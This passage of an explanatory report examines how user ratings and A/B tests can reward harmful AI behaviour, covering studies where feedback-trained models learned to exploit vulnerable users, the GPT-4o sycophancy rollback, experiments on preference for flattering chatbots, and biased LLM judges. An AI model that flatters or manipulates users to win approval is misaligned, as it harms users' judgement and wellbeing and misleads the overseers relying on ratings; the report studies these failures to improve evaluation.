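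Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to reversing only when they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously when told openly that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting hints, such as a message that seeks validation.

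The protection in therapy-talk came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. But a company couldn't easily have predicted which models would go wrong. Their behaviour before training on the ratings gave almost no indication, and neither did most safety benchmarks. A flattery benchmark did predict harm in action-advice, where models that flattered more became more harmful.

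Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In principle, this removes the effect of how strict or lenient a user is. The models still learned to exploit gameable users, which fits the argument that gameability is different from leniency.

GRPO makes rare behaviour harder to learn. The follow-up study sampled five answers per prompt, so a reply that the model gives 1% of the time would appear in only about 5% of groups. The earlier study's method picked the most extreme of 160 conversations, so it was much more likely to find such a reply. This may be one reason why the larger models in the follow-up did not learn the behaviour in therapy-talk. A company that trains on its users' most enthusiastic ratings uses a method closer to the earlier study's.

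The follow-up is recent, but it uses older models. The newest, Llama 3, came out in April 2024, and the largest is far smaller than current commercial assistants. Eshuijs and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the results extend to the largest models or to feedback from real people.

Tests on simulated users may not predict what training on real users' ratings will do. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking their simulated users questions raised the satisfaction score in both advice settings. At Meta, training on real users' hearts halved the number of follow-up questions. These findings don't contradict each other, because hearts and satisfaction scores are different signals, but a company that had tested its training only on simulated users might have expected more questions.

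### Do real users approve of harmful conversations?

Real users' ratings of Claude offer some evidence. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to flag conversations that could lead someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For instance, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting her, or write every message she sends to her partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

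In the thumbs data, all three kinds of flagged conversation had a higher share of positive ratings than conversations overall, and the pattern held across subjects. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and the conversation showed signs of harm, often a statement of regret. Users can therefore rate bad advice down once they have seen the result, but most rate before that happens.

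These figures don't show that the harmful content caused the approval. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of a different answer to the same person, and people who bring personal problems to an assistant may be more lenient about everything it writes. A company that trained directly on these ratings without adjusting for leniency would still reward the harmful conversations.

Anthropic's preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not have this strong a bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of problematic ones, though the model that classified the answers was somewhat inconsistent. Training on broader judgements seems to have removed most of the incentive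 that raw thumbs ratings would have created. But it did little to discourage problematic answers, so it would not correct an assistant that already gave them.

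## Deciding whether a new version is better

When a company compares a new version with the old one in an A/B test, random assignment gives both versions the same mix of lenient and strict users, apart from chance differences. But approval rates count only the users who click a rating, and a new version can change which users do so.

### Who rates during a test

Suppose both versions give ordinary answers to equal numbers of lenient and strict users. If everyone clicks equally readily, both versions score 57.5%. Now suppose something about the new version, such as a friendlier tone, makes lenient users twice as likely to click. They then supply two-thirds of its ratings:

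2/3 × 88.1% + 1/3 × 26.9% = 67.7%

Approval has risen by 10 points, although nobody likes the answers better. The new version's approval rate would also rise to 67.7% if half the strict users stopped using it and everyone else rated answers as before.

The company can look for such changes by counting ratings per answer. The table assumes that users normally rate 1% of answers.

| Version | Thumbs-up per 1,000 answers | Thumbs-down per 1,000 answers | Approval rate |
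|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 5.7 | 4.3 | 57.5% |
| Good answers | 7.3 | 2.7 | 72.6% |
| Ordinary answers, lenient users click twice as often | 10.2 | 4.8 | 67.7% |
| Ordinary answers, lenient users click 50% more often and strict users half as often | 7.3 | 2.7 | 72.8% |

A real improvement reduces the number of thumbs-down ratings. When lenient users click twice as often, thumbs-down ratings rise slightly and total ratings rise by half, so the company would probably notice that quality hadn't changed. But in the last row, the counts are almost identical to those for good answers, so the company couldn't use them to tell the difference.

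The company can use ratings from before the test to compare how lenient the two versions' raters are. If the people rating the new version used to approve 68% of answers, and the people rating the old version used to approve 57%, the new version has attracted more lenient raters. The company can then reweight the two groups to match in leniency. This works only for people who have rated before, and with a response rate of 0.6%, there may be few of them.

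### Asking, switching and panels

It is safer to pick answers at random and ask the users who receive them to rate them. The company should pick them before the assistant writes them, so that nothing in the conversation affects who gets asked. About 150 ratings per version are enough to tell ordinary answers from good ones, so each user would rarely see a request.

Some people will ignore the request, and the company can calculate how much their silence might matter. Suppose 80% of users reply, and 57.5% of those rating the old version approve, compared with 72.6% for the new one. Depending on whether none or all of the silent users were satisfied, true approval would be between 46% and 66% for the old version and between 58% and 78% for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the old version could still be better. They stop overlapping once about 87% of users reply. The worst case assumes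 that every silent user of the old version was satisfied and no silent user of the new version was, which is unlikely. But when most people don't answer, the company's conclusion depends heavily on what it assumes about them.

Another solution is to have each user rate both versions, in random order. In the running example, this takes about 105 people rating one answer from each version, compared with 300 people rating one answer each. It also removes the effect of lenient users clicking more often, because each user is compared with herself. The company should switch versions between conversations, since a version that takes over halfway through has to continue from the other one's answers.

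Comparisons within users still fail if the new version changes when people click. Suppose users are as satisfied as before, but each becomes twice as likely to click when satisfied and no more likely when dissatisfied. Each user's odds of giving a thumbs-up double, which looks like an improvement of 0.69 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of 2).

A company can also recruit a fixed panel to rate every release, which lets it compare versions that never ran at the same time. But panel members rate a lot of answers, and the most active raters on the freelance marketplace became more generous with practice. People who volunteer for a panel may also differ from other users. The company can add new members regularly and have everyone re-rate some stored answers to check whether their standards have changed.

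### Counting people instead of clicks

Even with the right raters, a company can be too confident in its result if it treats repeated ratings from one person as independent.

In Meta's test of assistants trained to attract heart emojis, Han and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if the million prompts per version were all independent. The moderate version, which put less weight on hearts, received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, with a p-value of 0.034. If the two versions were equally good at attracting hearts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 3.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was about 0.7% to about 19%.

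The result is 2.12 standard errors from zero, and significance at the usual 5% level requires 1.96. A 17% increase in the variance would bring the result down to that threshold, because (2.12 / 1.96)² is 1.17. Clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor as for repeated ratings, where m is now the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same user. Suppose a tenth of users send hearts on 1% of the messages they receive, and the rest never do. The overall rate is then 0.1%, the same as Meta's, and ρ is only 0.009. With 20 prompts per user, even this small correlation raises the variance by 17% and puts the result at the edge of significance.

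The more heavily trained version's 28% rise is much more robust. It is 5.87 standard errors from zero, so the variance would have to be nine times as high before the rise stopped being significant at the 5% level. With the same ρ, the variance would reach that level only with nearly 900 prompts per user.

The recalculation doesn't show that the 9.7% rise was due to chance. That figure is still the best estimate of the effect, and it fits with the larger rise in the version trained harder on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts, so the real sample may have been larger than the one in the calculation. But Han and colleagues don't report how prompts were spread across users, so readers can't tell whether the result would still be statistically significant in a correct test.

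A company that knows which user sent each prompt can easily run the correct test. For each version, it draws users at random, with replacement, from that version's group to form a new group of the same size, keeping all the prompts from every user it draws. It then recalculates the difference between versions. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies with the users drawn.

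### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known failure of this kind of testing, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days for being too flattering.

According to OpenAI, the update to its GPT-4o model combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those OpenAI already used in training.

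OpenAI then tested the combined model on fixed sets of prompts (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It adds that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful before the A/B test, and that users preferred the answers of a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

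OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may describe different stages of the review, but they disagree about how much OpenAI knew. Both agree that OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' objections. Its release process included no test for sycophancy.

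The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI also found that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

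OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it believed a combination of changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer the simpler explanation that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

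Changes that each pass when tested alone can still fail when combined, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 unit below an honest one, while each of three new signals scores it 3 units above. Each new signal takes 10% of the total weight. With one new signal, the honest answer leads by 0.6 units (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1). OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and not all of its changes were reward signals, so the example illustrates the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

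The case shows that a new version can have good thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage figures and still behave in ways the company considers unacceptable. It does not show that lenient users caused the problem, because OpenAI published no analysis by type of rater. Its account fits at least three explanations: lenient users may have clicked more often, most users may have liked the flattery, or a minority may have liked it very much. Requesting ratings from a random sample would reveal the first but not the other two.

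It is also unclear why people liked the model in the test but complained after launch. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may be as unrepresentative as the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Publicity may have mattered too. A user in a small test sees only her own conversations, in which praise for her idea might seem deserved. After the launch, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT praised everyone else's ideas just as highly.

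### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before launch. These volunteers could spot problems, but their approval rate would not reliably predict other users' approval.

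OpenAI did not say in either of its statements that it would stop training on thumbs ratings. In the first, it said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure this.

Giving testers more power to block releases also has drawbacks. Testers are a small group with their own standards and tastes, and they might reject a warmer style that is good for users. A company can reduce this risk by measuring what testers object to. For example, if they think a version flatters people, the company can write prompts containing bad plans and count how often each version endorses them.

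Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored model, GG, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI had kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

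After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An approval rate can't detect changes in such a small group. If all of these users switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, and they rated as often as everyone else, overall approval would rise by 0.07 percentage points. In the running example, detecting that rise would take nearly 8 million ratings per version, and the company would then see it as an improvement.

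### Do people rate agreeable answers higher?

OpenAI's account suggests that users reward agreement, but it had changed many things at once. Controlled experiments can vary the agreement alone.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them wrong, then read an answer that sided either with them or with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

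In both experiments, people rated the agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. In the live chats, those who talked to the agreeable chatbot were also more convinced they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants called the two kinds of chatbot objective or fair about equally often, so they may not have noticed that one was built to agree.

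The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people, some of whom were told that a person had written the answer. People gave higher ratings overall to answers they thought a person had written, but they preferred agreeable answers regardless of who they thought had written them. Across the three experiments, agreeable answers scored 9% to 15% higher.

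A 9% difference on a seven-point scale could have a large effect on thumbs-up rates. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the reported confidence interval. A shift of that size would raise an approval rate of 57.5% to about 70%. In the running example, flattery would then raise approval almost as much as improving answers from ordinary to good. As with gameable users, correcting for how strict each user is wouldn't remove this gain.

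However, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one. The disapproving chatbot treated people's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which few companies would want from an assistant. They acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral answers as agreement. The participants were also all in the United States. Flattery may not benefit a coding assistant as much as one that discusses a quarrel.

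In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If a company replaces thumbs-up ratings with comparisons, people may therefore still prefer the sycophantic one.

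Asking "Which answer was more useful?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" might therefore help, though the experiment didn't test that wording. A company could also copy the design of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which sets up four personas ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic and examines how people rate them and what people think and produce after using them. Testing several levels of agreement could show whether approval keeps rising as the flattery becomes excessive.

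### Predicting likes with a model

Testing a new version on users is slow and may expose them to a bad one, so companies also have language models judge its answers beforehand. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges predict real users' reactions, using conversations from a large Chinese assistant. The main test contained 1,000 answers with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. Each judge saw the conversation and predicted whether the user was satisfied, so guessing would be right half the time.

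| Judge | All answers | Answers users liked | Answers users disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 general models | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, the weakest | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| A model trained on about 17,000 likes and dislikes | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 general models predicted too often that the user was satisfied. Three people with customer-service experience each judged only 50 answers and scored 66% to 74%. Hong and colleagues used language models to filter out unclear test cases, so judges would probably do worse on unfiltered ratings.

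Differences in users' standards limit how accurately any judge can predict their ratings. In the running example, a judge that could perfectly distinguish ordinary answers from good ones, but had no information about the user, would be right 58% of the time on a test with equal numbers of likes and dislikes. With information about whether each user was lenient or strict, it would be right 79% of the time. Real answers vary much more in quality, which makes prediction easier, but the same limit applies. This limit may also explain why asking the judges to infer the user's expertise, goals and mood first raised their accuracy by an average of 4.5 points, while asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help.

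A judge that often misjudges individual users can still be useful for ranking versions, which is what a company needs it for. But its errors shrink the predicted difference between versions. If Claude Opus 4.7 had the same error rates on the running example as in this test, it would predict 67.6% approval for the ordinary assistant and 75.3% for the good one. The true gap of 15 points would shrink to about 8, or to less than 2 with DeepSeek V3. The company could correct for this if the judge had the same error rates on both versions.

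A judge model's errors can depend on which model wrote the answer. When GPT-5.2 compared answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose GPT-5.1's about 81% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own about 84% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 usually chose other companies' answers over Claude's. A company that uses its current model to judge the next one therefore can't assume that the judgments are unbiased.

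Training a judge on real ratings makes it better calibrated, and in a small check its verdicts agreed with human experts' choices 83% of the time. But the judge also learns any flaws in the ratings. The assistant's users had opted in to sharing their conversations, so the judge learned the standards and tastes of volunteers. If users like flattery, a judge that accurately predicts their likes will recommend a flattering version. Wordiness was the most common fault among the 1,000 disliked answers, at 34%, and flattery was not one of the ten fault categories.

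Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A good score on predicted hearts shouldn't be enough to approve a release, since HH had also done well with users.

### Measuring what happens later

Some effects of an answer appear only after the user acts on it. A company can check whether the assistant's code passed its tests, whether the user came back with the same problem, or whether she still approves of the advice a week later.

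Suppose a new version flatters users so that ordinary advice seems good to them, which raises immediate approval from 57.5% to 72.6%. A week later, half of them have followed the advice and regret it, and they now put its quality at −1. Approval in that half falls to 42.5%, which brings the new version's average down to 57.6%, almost the same as before the change. The low approval in Claude conversations where users had acted on advice and come to harm is consistent with this.

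Companies already record whether users return, but using this as the measure doesn't solve the problem of flattery. People came back to HH more often, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they would return to the agreeable chatbot. A long-term measure has to track whether the assistant helped, and people may keep returning to one that doesn't help.

Cheng and colleagues found one such measure in the letters participants wrote to the other person in their imagined dispute. About 75% of those who read the less agreeable answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the agreeable one. Even this measure depends on a judgement about what a good outcome is, since apologising isn't always right. In these disputes the community had already decided that the participant was at fault, whereas a company usually has only the user's side.

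Later outcomes are harder to collect than clicks. Many answers have no outcome that anyone could check, and disappointed users may not reply to a follow-up question. A company would need to choose the conversations at random, put the same effort into following up on both versions, and report how many people didn't reply.
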